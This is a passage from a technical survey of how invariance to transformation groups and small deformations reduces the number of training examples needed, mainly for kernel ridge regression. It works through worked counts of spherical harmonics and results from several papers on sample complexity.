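where dim A is the dimension of the space of linear functions that average to zero over every orbit. For 16 by 16 inputs, d is 256. The only linear functions that all shifts leave unchanged are multiples of the total brightness, so dim A is 255. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the expected error beyond the noise is 256/743, or about 0.34, before averaging and 1/743, or about 0.0013, afterwards. Least squares without averaging would need about 190,000 examples to do as well.

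The saving is this large because invariance leaves only one number to learn. The model can then use only total brightness, which is nearly useless for recognising digits. In this setting the saving depends on dim A and not directly on the size of the group. For example, invariance to every rearrangement of the 256 pixels gives the same dim A as invariance to the 256 shifts.

Averaging requires computing the predictor |G| times. For linear regression, *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) proves that a well-chosen average over fewer transformations can match the error bound for exact invariance up to a constant factor. The number of transformations needed grows only logarithmically with |G|, but linearly with the number of training examples.

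For trained networks, the gain may be small. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) examines models that predict the stress in an elastic material, where reflecting the load reflects the stress. Averaging each model's prediction with its reflected counterpart improved every model, but only slightly. The method also trains on reflected examples, which may have left little asymmetry for the average to remove.

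### What an invariance oracle would be worth

Anselmi and colleagues conjecture that transformations, such as changes of position, scale and viewpoint, account for most of the difficulty of recognising objects. If a representation were invariant to them, a learner might need only a few labelled examples, as a child does.

They tested this by classifying computer-generated images as cars or airplanes. The classifier gave each test image the label of the training image whose raw pixels correlated with it most strongly. In the unrectified version, the objects varied in position, scale, lighting and rotation, including rotation in depth. In the rectified version, they all had the same position, scale, lighting and viewpoint. Each test used 74 randomly chosen images, and they repeated the experiment over 100 random splits into training and test images. The rectified task was much easier, and one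 training image per class was enough for good accuracy.

Anselmi and colleagues describe the rectification as the work of an oracle. They rendered the images from 3D models, so they could set the viewpoint and lighting directly, but a network would have to remove these variations using only the pixels. The experiment therefore shows how much invariance would help, not that a network can achieve it. For rotation in depth, exact invariance may be impossible, because a picture of a car from the front does not show its back. The experiment also used only two classes, with very different shapes.

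They support the conjecture with a proof for shifts. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015) gives a clearer version of the proof. A linear classifier multiplies each of the d pixel values by a weight and adds the results. Covering the set of weight vectors of length at most 1 takes about (1/ε)^d balls of radius ε. The number of examples needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of balls, and so to d. If all the images lie in a subspace of s dimensions, the number of examples needed is proportional to s instead.

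If an object that fits in a square of k by k pixels is always in the same place on a blank background of rk by rk pixels, the images span k² dimensions. If the object can be anywhere, it has r² non-overlapping positions, each with its own k² pixels, so together the images span all r²k² dimensions. An oracle that centred the object would therefore reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of r². For a 16 by 16 object in a 64 by 64 image, centring reduces the number of dimensions from 4,096 to 256 and the number of examples needed by a factor of 16.

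This is far less than the 2,401 positions where the object fits in the image. The covering bound of Sokolić and colleagues grows with the covering number itself, whereas this argument depends only on its logarithm. The proof covers only linear classifiers, although the 2015 paper states without proof that a similar conclusion holds for nonlinear ones. It also notes that small deformations have a much smaller effect on the number of dimensions, so this argument implies a smaller reduction in samples for them.

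### Invariance from stored templates

Anselmi and colleagues also propose a way to replace the oracle. The system stores a template image t together with all its transformed versions, g·t. It then computes the inner product of a new image x with each version. Shifts and other transformations that preserve inner products satisfy

⟨g·x, t⟩ = ⟨x, g⁻¹·t⟩,

where g⁻¹ undoes g. Transforming the image therefore only reorders the list of inner products.

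For signals of four values that wrap around at the ends, the template (1, −1, 0, 0) has four shifted versions, whose inner products with the signal (1, 2, 0, 0) are −1, 2, 0 and −1. Shifting the signal to (0, 1, 2, 0) gives −1, −1, 2 and 0, the same values in a different order, so their histogram, maximum (2) and mean square (1.5) are invariant to shifts. Keeping only the maximum gives the max filter of Cahill and colleagues. Combining the histograms from several templates gives a *signature*, an invariant list of numbers that can also distinguish different orbits. The number of templates needed to tell n images apart to a given precision grows only with the logarithm of n.

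The template does not have to resemble the new image. A system could store unlabelled views of one moving object and later compute an invariant signature for an unrelated object from a single image. This reduces the need for labelled examples but requires unlabelled views of transforming objects and memory for |G| versions of every template. The invariance is exact only for a group of transformations that preserve inner products. For changes such as a face turning in depth, Anselmi and colleagues obtain only approximate invariance, using templates from the same class of objects.

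### How the benefit depends on the dataset

Even with a large set of transformations, few images in a particular dataset may be transformed versions of one another. Suppose one dataset contains ten objects, each photographed at ten angles in the image plane, and another contains a hundred objects, each photographed once. A rotation-invariant model has only ten distinct cases to learn in the first dataset but a hundred in the second.

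In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, Zhu, An and Huang (2021) measure this with a *sample cover*. They define the distance between two images as the length of the shortest path between them, where movement within the orbit of any training image adds no length. A sample cover at resolution ε is a subset of the training images such that every training image is within distance ε of some member. The sample covering number is the size of the smallest such subset. At ε = 0, it is 10 for the first dataset and 100 for the second.

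For invariant models with outputs between −B and B, they prove that

Rademacher complexity ≤ 24B √(N₀/n),

where N₀ is the sample covering number at ε = 0 and n is the number of training examples. The Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and a low value guarantees a small gap between training and test error. It can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only if N₀ is less than n/576. Real datasets rarely come close. No two images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are rotated copies of each other, so for rotation N₀ equals n.

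Zhu and colleagues therefore also assume that the model is Lipschitz with constant κ. The bound can then use a cover at a larger ε, which may have far fewer members, but it gains an extra error term that grows with κε.

They estimated sample covering numbers on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. The number was smallest for cropping on CIFAR-10 and for changing the viewpoint on ShapeNet. They then trained ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on randomly transformed copies of the images. The table gives its test accuracy in percent.

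| Transformation | CIFAR-10, 100 images per class | CIFAR-10, 1,000 per class | CIFAR-10, all images | ShapeNet, 100 per class | ShapeNet, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 68.6 | 85.4 | 67.8 | 91.8 |
| Flipping | 44.2 | 75.1 | 89.7 | 69.8 | 92.1 |
| Rotation | 47.0 | 76.1 | 89.9 | 70.3 | 91.9 |
| Cropping | 50.5 | 81.8 | 92.5 | 74.9 | 92.6 |
| Viewpoint | – | – | – | 78.1 | 94.4 |

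On each dataset, the transformation with the smallest sample covering number gave the highest accuracy, although the comparison covers only three or four transformations. The table also gives a rough estimate of how much data cropping saves. On CIFAR-10, training with cropping on 1,000 images per class gave 81.8% accuracy, while training without it on all 5,000 images per class gave 85.4%. Cropping therefore raised accuracy less than using five times as much data did.

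The sample covering number concerns only the gap between training and test error, so a transformation can score well on it and still make the training images harder to fit. Zhu and colleagues showed this trade-off on ShapeNet by gradually increasing the penalty on a network for changing its output when the viewpoint changed. The gap shrank steadily, from 8.2 percentage points to 1.0. Test accuracy rose from 91.8% to 94.7% under a moderate penalty but fell back to 91.9% under the heaviest, because training accuracy had dropped to 92.9%.

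## The exact saving for a symmetry group

The covering bound and the linear regression example give very different estimates of how much data invariance saves. Bietti and colleagues prove a more definite result for kernel ridge regression, which is not limited to linear functions. They show that building in invariance to a finite group G reduces the data needed by a factor that approaches |G| as the number of examples grows. With fewer examples, the saving can be much smaller, depending on the group.

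### Harmonics on a sphere

The proof assumes that each input is a list of d numbers scaled to length 1, so that inputs lie on a sphere, and that all points on the sphere are equally likely. Real images are not spread out like this, but the assumption makes an exact count possible.

Any reasonable function on a circle is a sum of sine and cosine waves. *Spherical harmonics* do the same job on a sphere. They are polynomials in the coordinates, and their degree k acts as a frequency: low-degree harmonics vary slowly over the sphere and high-degree ones vary quickly. The number of independent harmonics of degree k is

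N(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · C(k + d − 3, d − 2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

For d = 6, there are 6 harmonics of degree 1, the coordinates x₁ to x₆. There are 20 of degree 2, because six coordinates have 21 products of two (counting squares), but the squares add up to 1 on the sphere, which removes one.

Now let G be the six cyclic shifts of the coordinates, which wrap around at the end. The only invariant harmonic of degree 1 is the sum x₁ + … + x₆. There are three of degree 2: the sum of the products of neighbours (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₆x₁), and the same sum for coordinates two places apart and three places apart. If G instead contains all 720 permutations of the coordinates, the only invariant harmonic of degree 2 is the sum of the products of all pairs of coordinates.

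Bietti and colleagues write γ_d(k) for the fraction of degree-k harmonics that are invariant. The table gives the counts for d = 6.

| Degree k | All harmonics | Invariant to 6 cyclic shifts | Invariant to all 720 permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 (1 in 6) | 1 (1 in 6) |
| 2 | 20 | 3 (1 in 6.7) | 1 (1 in 20) |
| 3 | 50 | 9 (1 in 5.6) | 2 (1 in 25) |
| 4 | 105 | 18 (1 in 5.8) | 3 (1 in 35) |
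| 10 | 1,716 | 287 (1 in 6.0) | 15 (1 in 114) |
| 20 | 19,481 | 3,246 (1 in 6.0) | 83 (1 in 235) |

For both groups, the fraction tends to 1/|G| as the degree grows. It is close to 1/6 for shifts even at low degrees, but for permutations it is still far from 1/720 at degree 20 and has fallen only to about 1/544 by degree 100.

A formula for γ_d(k) explains the difference:

γ_d(k) = (1/|G|) Σ_g E[P_{d,k}(⟨g·x, x⟩)].

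The inner product ⟨g·x, x⟩ measures how similar an input is to its transformed copy. P_{d,k} is a Legendre polynomial, an oscillating function that equals 1 when the input and its copy are identical, so the identity contributes exactly 1/|G|. The contribution of every other transformation goes to zero as k grows, because P_{d,k} oscillates faster and its positive and negative values cancel.

At degree 1, P_{d,1}(t) is t, and its average is the share of coordinates that g leaves in place. A cyclic shift leaves none in place and contributes nothing. Swapping two of the six coordinates leaves four in place, so each swap contributes two thirds as much as the identity. A swap changes most inputs only slightly, so slowly varying functions are already nearly invariant to it. Requiring exact invariance to swaps therefore rules out few low-degree functions that other permutations don't already rule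 out.

### The invariant kernel

Many kernels depend only on the inner product of the two inputs, K(x, x′) = κ(⟨x, x′⟩). The arc-cosine kernel is one of them. The *invariant kernel* averages such a kernel over the group:

K_G(x, x′) = (1/|G|) Σ_g κ(⟨g·x, x′⟩).

For images and shifts, the invariant kernel is the average similarity between one image and all shifted copies of the other. Take x = (1, 0, 0, 0) and its shifted copy x′ = (0, 1, 0, 0). The ordinary kernel gives κ(0) for this pair and κ(1) for x with itself. The invariant kernel gives (κ(1) + 3κ(0))/4 in both cases, so neither it nor any function built from it distinguishes x from x′.

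We can compare the two kernels by writing a function as a sum of harmonics with coefficients a. The function's squared norm under the ordinary kernel is the sum of a²/μ_k, where μ_k is the kernel's eigenvalue at degree k. For the arc-cosine kernel, μ_k falls roughly as k^(−(d+2)), so with d = 6, doubling the degree of a harmonic while keeping its coefficient fixed multiplies its contribution to the squared norm by about 256. Bietti and colleagues show that the invariant kernel has the same eigenvalues but keeps only the invariant harmonics.

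The error of kernel ridge regression has two main parts. The *approximation error* comes from the penalty on the norm, which pulls the fit away from the true function f* even with unlimited data:

A(λ) = min over f of ‖f − f*‖² + λ‖f‖²_K.

Here the first norm is the root-mean-square difference and the second is the kernel's. If f* is invariant, its coefficients on the non-invariant harmonics are zero. Giving f a nonzero coefficient there would increase both terms, so the best f contains only invariant harmonics, even under the ordinary kernel. The two kernels penalise these harmonics equally, so their approximation errors are the same for any λ. The gain has to come from the other part of the error, the *estimation error*, which is due to having a limited number of noisy examples.

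The estimation error is roughly the noise variance times the *degrees of freedom*, divided by n. The degrees of freedom are the sum of μ_k/(μ_k + λ) over the harmonics. Each term is close to 1 if μ_k is much larger than λ and close to 0 if μ_k is much smaller, so the sum is roughly the number of coefficients the method has to estimate.

Suppose, as a simplification, that λ keeps every harmonic up to degree 4 and none above it. With d = 6, the ordinary kernel then has 182 coefficients to estimate, the shift-invariant kernel 32 and the permutation-invariant kernel 8. Invariance lowers the estimation error by factors of 5.7 and 23. If λ keeps harmonics up to degree 20, the counts are 95,634, 15,950 and 517, and the factors are 6.0 and 185. For permutations, the factor reaches 360, half of the full saving, only at degree 47, where the ordinary kernel has nearly five million coefficients. A small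 λ helps only when there are enough examples to estimate that many coefficients, so the full saving appears only with a very large training set.

### The theorem

Bietti and colleagues turn this count into a bound on the error. Besides uniform inputs on the sphere, they make four assumptions:

- Capacity: the degrees of freedom of the ordinary kernel grow no faster than λ^(−1/α) as λ shrinks, for some α > 1. This holds if the kernel's eigenvalues fall fast enough.
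- Source: f* is smooth enough relative to the kernel. A number r measures this smoothness. A value of 1/2 means roughly that f* has a finite norm, and a smaller value allows rougher functions. The theorem needs r > (α − 1)/(2α).
- Invariance: f* is exactly invariant to G.
- Noise: the variance of the noise in the labels is bounded.

For large enough n and a suitable λ, the expected squared error beyond the noise is then at most

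C (ν/n)^(2αr/(2αr + 1)).

The ordinary kernel satisfies the same bound, with the same C, but with ν = 1. The bound for the invariant kernel with n examples is therefore the same as the bound for the ordinary kernel with n/ν examples.

The number ν is the largest value of γ_d(k) over all degrees k at or above a cutoff. The cutoff is the highest degree for which the invariant harmonics below it are few enough not to dominate the error. The cutoff rises with the number of examples n, so ν falls towards 1/|G|.

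For the arc-cosine kernel with d = 6 and r = 1/2, α is 1.6 and the exponent is about 0.62. If ν is 1/6, the invariant kernel reaches the same error bound with a sixth of the examples. With the same number of examples, its bound is about a third as large. Part of this reduction comes from a smaller λ. The invariant kernel has less estimation error at any given λ, so the penalty can be weaker, which also reduces the approximation error.

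Bietti and colleagues also prove that the factor |G| is asymptotically minimax optimal. For large n, every learning method has an error at least as large as this bound, up to a constant factor, on some invariant function that satisfies the source condition. A method could still do better on a narrower set of functions. The exponent is the same with and without invariance, so the error in learning a rough function in high dimensions still falls very slowly.

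The theorem compares two upper bounds, so it does not by itself prove that the ordinary kernel needs |G| times as many examples to learn an invariant function. The lower bound without invariance does not prove it either, because that bound concerns the hardest of all functions that satisfy the source condition, and that function need not be invariant.

### How quickly the full saving appears

The more cycles a permutation has, the more slowly its contribution to γ_d(k) disappears. A cycle is a set of coordinates that the permutation moves around in a loop, and a coordinate that stays in place counts as its own cycle. Shifting 100 coordinates by one place makes a single cycle, while swapping two of them makes 99.

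Bietti and colleagues work out three examples. The table applies their formulas to d = 100.

| Group | Full saving, \|G\| | Bound on the gap between γ_d(k) and 1/\|G\| shrinks as |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shifts of all 100 coordinates | 100 | k^(−44) |
| Separate cyclic shifts in ten blocks of 10 | 10^10 | k^(−4) |
| All permutations | 9 × 10^157 | k^(−1) |

The largest groups thus offer the largest savings but reach them most slowly. In the block group, a transformation can shift one block and leave the other 90 coordinates in place, so it has many cycles. For the group of all permutations, the slow rate comes from the few permutations that move hardly any coordinates. Setting those aside gives a smaller guaranteed saving, about 8 × 10^65, but the remaining term shrinks faster, as k^(−25).

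Image shifts follow the same pattern as the first row. For a 16 by 16 image, 1 of the 256 linear harmonics and 129 of the 32,895 quadratic ones (1 in 255) are shift-invariant. Even the simplest functions can therefore get nearly the full 256-fold saving. The general bound for cyclic shifts is uninformative when d is 12 or less, but the exact counts for d = 6 show that the fraction of invariant harmonics can settle quickly for small d too.

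They also tested the theory on artificial data with up to 5,000 training examples. The target was a step function of one direction on the sphere, averaged over the group to make it invariant. With d = 6 and a target invariant to all permutations, the permutation-invariant kernel saved more examples than kernels that used only cyclic or block shifts. With d = 12, they compared shifts within six blocks of 2 (a group of 64) and within two blocks of 6 (a group of 36). As the theory predicts, the improvement took more training examples to appear for the blocks of 2, even though that group is larger. Because the data were built to meet the theory's assumptions, these tests check the predicted order of the savings but don't show whether the savings would occur on natural data.

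### When the dimension is large

Bietti and colleagues hold the dimension d fixed and let the number of examples n grow without limit. This may be unrealistic for images, because the number of harmonics up to a given degree grows so fast with d. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, instead let d and n grow together, with n proportional to some power of d.

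In this regime, kernel ridge regression learns one degree at a time. If n is well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), the ordinary kernel learns the part of the target made up of harmonics up to degree ℓ and almost nothing of the rest. An invariant kernel learns the same part once n is well above d^(ℓ−α). The exponent α (unrelated to the α of the capacity condition) is called the group's *degeneracy*. At each fixed degree, the ratio of all harmonics to invariant ones grows as d^α. The saving is therefore a factor of d^α. Cyclic shifts in one or two dimensions have α = 1. For square images with invariance only to horizontal shifts, α is 1/2, so the saving is √d, the width of the image.

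This result gives the error for each invariant target, rather than a worst-case bound. It therefore fills the gap in the earlier comparison by showing that, at least in this regime, the ordinary kernel does need about d^α times as many examples. The theorems cover only groups with α of at most 1, and they require a polynomial activation function for groups other than one-dimensional cyclic shifts.

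Mei and colleagues checked the prediction with d = 30, using shift-invariant targets of degree 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary kernel's error dropped when n was on the order of d, d² and d³ (30, 900 and 27,000), respectively. The invariant kernel's error dropped when n was on the order of 1, d and d² (1, 30 and 900).

The two theories give different savings because they take different limits of the same fraction, γ_d(k). Bietti and colleagues fix the dimension and raise the degree, which takes the fraction to 1/|G|. Mei and colleagues fix the degree and raise the dimension. Both give a saving of d for cyclic shifts, but they would give very different savings for the group of all permutations. In *Invariant Kernels*, Díaz, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2025) count the permutation-invariant polynomials up to a fixed degree and find that the number does not depend on the dimension d, as long as d is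 at least the degree. Up to degree 4, there are 12. With 100 coordinates, there are 4,598,126 polynomials up to degree 4, so invariance reduces the number of coefficients by a factor of about 383,000. This factor grows as a power of d and is far smaller than the size of the group, 100!.

An infinite group may save only a factor of d. Mei and colleagues give the example of signals made of d fixed frequency components, whose labels stay the same when the signal shifts by any distance, including fractions of a pixel. There are infinitely many such shifts, but α is still 1. Counting the transformed copies of each example would therefore overestimate the saving.

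Typical image datasets seem closer to the second regime. MNIST images have d = 784 pixels, and the 60,000 training images number between d and d². If the images were spread evenly over the sphere, the ordinary kernel could learn only linear functions from that many examples. But they vary much more in some directions than in others, so their effective dimension is lower than 784. Mei and colleagues tested this by applying random cyclic shifts to MNIST digits and keeping only the strongest 20 to 784 frequency components. The invariant kernel needed far fewer examples than the ordinary one to reach the same classification error. The saving at first grew roughly in proportion to the number of components. It then levelled off because the later components vary too little to add much to the effective dimension, which makes the pixel count a poor guide to the saving for real images.

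### Averaging the output and adding transformed copies

Another way to use a known symmetry with an ordinary kernel is to average its predictions over the group after training. This greatly reduced the error in Elesedy and Zaidi's linear regression example, but Mei and colleagues prove that it hardly helps in their setting. When n is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the ordinary kernel has already learned the part of the target up to degree ℓ. That part is invariant, so there is little non-invariant error for averaging to remove. The remaining error is the higher-degree part of the target, which the kernel has not learned and averaging cannot supply. For shifts, the invariant kernel can learn one more degree from the same number of examples.

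The other way is data augmentation, which adds every transformed copy of each training example. For kernel ridge regression and a finite group, augmentation gives exactly the same predictor as the invariant kernel, so it saves as many labelled examples. But it requires much more computation. With 1,000 images and 256 shifts, the table of similarities between training images grows from one million entries to about 66 billion.

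### Continuous groups

If a group is infinite, 1/|G| is zero, and the fraction of invariant harmonics can keep falling as the degree rises. For example, a function on a sphere in three dimensions may be unchanged when the sphere rotates about its vertical axis. Exactly one of the 2k + 1 harmonics of degree k is invariant to these rotations. That leaves 21 of the 441 harmonics up to degree 20, and 101 of the 10,201 up to degree 100. The saving therefore grows without limit as the number of examples increases.

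Geometrically, a function with this symmetry depends only on latitude. Its values along one line from pole to pole determine it everywhere, so the learner faces a one-dimensional problem instead of a two-dimensional one. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove a general version of this result. Their inputs lie on a compact manifold M, a smooth space of finite size such as a sphere or the surface of a ring. The *quotient space* M/G treats each orbit as a single point. For a target with s square-integrable derivatives, the error beyond the noise is at most proportional to

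(σ² vol(M/G)/n)^(s/(s + q/2)),

where σ² is the noise variance, q is the dimension of the quotient space and vol(M/G) is its volume (its length if q is 1, or its area if q is 2). Without invariance, the dimension and volume of M take their place. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate for all such targets.

The formula includes two kinds of saving. One comes from a continuous group, which lowers the dimension and so makes the error fall faster as n grows. For the sphere rotating about its axis, the dimension q is 1 instead of 2. If s is 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Reducing the error bound to a hundredth of its value then takes about 316 times as many examples, instead of 1,000 times without invariance.

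Taking the quotient by a finite group G divides the volume by |G| but leaves the dimension unchanged. If the target is invariant only to a half-turn about the axis, the quotient space has half the area of the sphere, which has the same effect as doubling the sample size n. This is the same factor |G| that Bietti and colleagues found, extended to any compact manifold.

The drop in dimension equals the dimension of the largest orbits, which can be smaller than that of the group. Specifying a rotation of the sphere takes three numbers, so the group of all rotations has dimension three. But its only orbit is the sphere, which has dimension two. The quotient space is therefore a single point, and the only invariant functions are constants.

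The more general result needed a different way of counting. Bietti and colleagues consider the fraction of functions at each frequency that are invariant, which works on the sphere but can fail elsewhere. Tahmasebi and Jegelka give the example of a torus, where each point is described by two angles, and require invariance to a half-turn in the first angle. A wave is then invariant only if its frequency in that angle is even. At some overall frequencies all the waves are invariant and at others none are, so the fraction does not converge. Tahmasebi and Jegelka instead count all the invariant functions up to a given frequency, and as that frequency grows, their share of all functions counted approaches half.

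The label of a cloud of m points in three-dimensional space may be invariant to moving the whole cloud, rotating it and listing the points in a different order. By their count, the first two symmetries lower the dimension from 3m to 3m − 6, and the third multiplies the effective number of examples by m!. For ten points, the dimension falls from 30 to 24 and the factor is about 3.6 million. As with other permutation groups, that factor applies in the limit of many examples.

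The drop in dimension also helps when there are no labels. Vigder, Hoyos and colleagues (2026), in *Group Invariant Spectral Embedding*, study a method that places data points on a low-dimensional map according to their similarities. The method uses an operator estimated from the data, with a random error proportional to n^(−1/2) ε^(−1/2 − D/4), where ε sets how close two points must be to count as similar and D is the dimension of the data. An invariant kernel reduces D by the dimension of the group, provided that no transformation except the identity leaves any point fixed. For rotations in three dimensions and ε = 0.01, the invariant kernel gives the same random error with a thousandth of the data.

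### Computing an invariant predictor

These savings are in the number of examples needed, not in computation. Averaging a kernel directly takes |G| evaluations for every pair of inputs, which is impossible for all permutations of 100 coordinates. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* that exact invariance does not require this averaging. Their algorithm draws a small random set of transformations before it uses the data. It then fits a function and removes every component that these transformations would change. With high probability, the result is exactly invariant to the whole group, even if the group is infinite. The running time grows only polynomially with n and d and does not depend on the size of the group, but the algorithm needs a way to draw random transformations from the group.

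Soleymani and colleagues also consider a learner that does not know the symmetry in advance. They assume that the true group is a subgroup of a known finite group and contains at least a fixed share of that group's members. For kernels with a finite number of harmonics, their algorithm identifies the true group from the labelled data and achieves the same optimal sample complexity as when the group is known.

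## The saving for small deformations

The exact savings for shifts and permutations rely on the transformations forming a group, which small deformations do not. Exact invariance to small changes can also be too strict a requirement. For example, repeated swaps of neighbours can put a row of 20 pixels in any of 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so a function invariant to every such swap could depend only on the pixels' brightness values, not their positions.

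Since deformations leave labels only nearly unchanged, Bietti and colleagues extend their theorem to targets that are stable instead of exactly invariant.

### Averaging over a set that is not a group

The inputs are still lists of d numbers on a sphere, but G can now be any set of permutations that contains the inverse of each member. Each permutation σ has a weight h(σ) of zero or more. The weights add up to 1, and a permutation has the same weight as its inverse. The *smoothing operator* replaces a function with its weighted average:

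S_G f(x) = Σ_σ h(σ) f(σ·x).

If G is a group with equal weights, the operator averages over orbits. It is then a projection, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. For other sets, it acts more like a blur, and applying it again smooths the function further.

Take six coordinates on a ring, with a weight of 1/2 on leaving them in place and 1/4 on a shift by one place in either direction. The operator multiplies each of the six linear harmonics by a factor:

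| Linear functions | Factor, equal average over all 6 shifts | Factor, weighted average over shifts of at most one place |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the coordinates | 1 | 1 |
| Two waves with one cycle around the ring | 0 | 3/4 |
| Two waves with two cycles | 0 | 1/4 |
| Alternating sum, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + x₅ − x₆ | 0 | 0 |
| Mean factor | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The group average keeps or removes each function entirely. The local average keeps most of a function that varies slowly around the ring and removes one that changes sign at every step.

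The mean factor at degree k replaces γ_d(k), the fraction of harmonics that are invariant. The contribution of every permutation except the identity still vanishes as the degree rises, so the mean factor tends to the identity's weight. This weight is 1/2 in this example, and 1/|G| if all members of G have equal weight. A large gain therefore requires an average that spreads its weight over many transformations.

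The theory also requires that no factor be negative. Symmetric weights do not guarantee this, although Bietti and colleagues state that they do. With a weight of 1/3 on each of the same three shifts, for example, the factor for the alternating sum would be −1/3. Applying the average twice avoids the problem because it squares every factor.

### The theorem for stable targets

The stable kernel uses the same weights:

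K_G(x, x′) = Σ_σ h(σ) κ(⟨σ·x, x′⟩).

Its eigenvalue for a harmonic of degree k is μ_k, the ordinary kernel's eigenvalue, times that harmonic's factor. Theorem 13 of Bietti and colleagues assumes that the ordinary kernel's eigenvalues, in decreasing order, fall at least as fast as m^(−α), where m is the position in the list and α > 1. It keeps the assumption of bounded noise but replaces exact invariance with a new source condition:

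f* = S_G^r T_K^r g, for some function g of bounded size.

T_K multiplies each harmonic of degree k by μ_k, and the power r applies to the factors of both operators. The target f* must therefore be a smoothed function, with small coefficients wherever the factors are small. In the six-coordinate example, f* may contain the slow waves but not the alternating sum. For a group, the other operator's factors are all 0 or 1, so the condition reduces to exact invariance plus the earlier smoothness assumption.

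For large enough n and a suitable ridge penalty, the expected squared error beyond the noise is at most

C (ν^(1/α)/n)^(2αr/(2αr + 1)).

As in the theorem for groups, ν is the largest value of γ_d(k) for degrees k at or above a cutoff that rises with n. The ordinary kernel has a similar bound with 1 in place of ν^(1/α). The gain in examples is therefore a factor of (1/ν)^(1/α), compared with 1/ν for a group.

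The gain is weaker because only the mean of the factors is known. Suppose 10,000 harmonics have a mean factor of 1/100. If 100 of them have a factor of 1 and the rest have a factor of 0, as happens when the transformations form a group, the number of coefficients to estimate falls by a factor of 100. But all 10,000 could have a factor of 1/100. Every eigenvalue is then 100 times smaller, and because the eigenvalues fall as m^(−α), the number that remain above the penalty falls only by a factor of 100^(1/α), which is 10 for α = 2. The proof shows that equal factors are the worst case, so the theorem guarantees only this smaller reduction.

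The loss is small for the arc-cosine kernel, where α is (d + 2)/(d − 1), or about 1.16 for d = 20. It is larger for kernels that favour smoother functions.

With the stable kernel, averaging over a wider set of deformations leaves less to estimate but can increase the approximation error. An invariant target has the same approximation error under the ordinary and invariant kernels. Under the stable kernel, however, a coefficient on a harmonic with a factor of 1/4 adds four times as much to the squared norm as it does under the ordinary kernel. The more a part of the target responds to deformations, the more the penalty shrinks it.

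Theorem 13 does not show how large this disadvantage is. It affects the bound through the constant C, which may be smaller for the ordinary kernel, so the ratio of sample sizes in the two bounds can overstate the saving. Bietti and colleagues suggest balancing the two kinds of smoothing by changing κ or by averaging several times, and leave a precise analysis to future work. They prove that the saving for groups is the best possible, but give no such proof for small deformations.

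### A discrete model of deformations

To apply the theorem, Bietti and colleagues define a set of permutations that resemble deformations. Pixels sit at d positions on a ring, and σ(u) is the new position of the pixel at u. The set Φ_ε contains every permutation that satisfies

|σ(u) − σ(u′) − (u − u′)| ≤ ε |u − u′|

for all pairs of positions, with differences that wrap around the ring. The number ε limits how much the separation of two pixels can change relative to their original distance, as sup|∇τ| does for a continuous deformation.

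With ε = 0, all separations stay the same, so Φ₀ contains only the d shifts. With ε = 1, two neighbours could end up 0, 1 or 2 places apart, counting in the original direction, but 0 is impossible because two pixels cannot share a position. The d steps around the ring must add up to a multiple of d, so they are either all 1 or all 2. Steps of 1 give a shift. If d is even, steps of 2 would send different pixels to the same position, so Φ₁ also contains only shifts. If d is odd, doubling every position also satisfies the definition, although this is not a small deformation.

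The first useful case is ε = 2, which allows steps of −1, 1, 2 and 3. A permutation in Φ₂ can swap two neighbours or reverse three in a row, at many places at once, as long as each reversed triple has an unmoved pixel on both sides. The number of such combinations grows exponentially with d, and Bietti and colleagues prove that Φ₂ has at least about 1.714^d members. For d = 20 this bound is 48,000, compared with 20 shifts. The actual number is higher, since swaps and reversals that leave two given neighbours in place give 12,404 permutations for d = 20, and combining each with the 20 shifts gives 248,080.

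On the ring, Φ₂ also contains some drastic changes, such as the map that mirrors the whole signal and, for d = 20, the map that triples every position. The inverse of the tripling map multiplies positions by 7 and is not in Φ₂, which contradicts the claim in Proposition 14 that Φ₂ contains the inverse of each of its maps. Excluding such maps fixes the definition, and the lower bound on the size still holds because it counts only combinations of local moves.

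### How much of the set's size becomes a saving

With equal weights, the mean factor tends to 1/|Φ₂|, so the size of the set determines the eventual gain. But a swap of two neighbours leaves every other pixel in place, and its contribution shrinks only as 1/k. Proposition 14 sets aside the permutations that move very few pixels and guarantees a smaller gain that arrives sooner. For a chosen number η below 1/4,

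γ_d(k) ≤ C b^(−d) + O(k^(−ηd)), where b = (2η)^(2η) · 1.714^(1 − 2η) / e^(2η).

The first term gives an eventual gain of b^d, up to the constant C. A larger η sets aside more permutations, which lowers b but makes the second term shrink faster.

| η | Base b | b^d for d = 20 | b^d for d = 100 | Second term for d = 100 shrinks as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.54 | 5,400 | 4.6 × 10^18 | k^(−1) |
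| 0.05 | 1.17 | 22 | 5.2 million | k^(−5) |
| 0.07 | 1.05 | 2.6 | 120 | k^(−7) |

These figures leave out C, the constant in the second term and the power 1/α. For the arc-cosine kernel with d = 20, including the power reduces the saving from 5,400-fold to about 1,700-fold, and from 22-fold to about 14-fold. The 14-fold saving is smaller than the 20-fold saving that exact invariance to shifts alone would give.

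The convergence is fast in the degree k but slow in the number of examples n. Bietti and colleagues describe it as fast even for large d because the exponent ηd grows with the dimension. But the number of harmonics up to degree k grows roughly as k^(d−1), so reaching a higher degree takes far more data. For the arc-cosine kernel with d = 100, r = 1/2 and η = 0.05, their estimate of the second term shrinks at best as n^(−0.025), so halving it would take more than a trillion times as many examples. The corresponding term for cyclic shifts shrinks as n^(−0.22), and halving it takes about 24 times as many.

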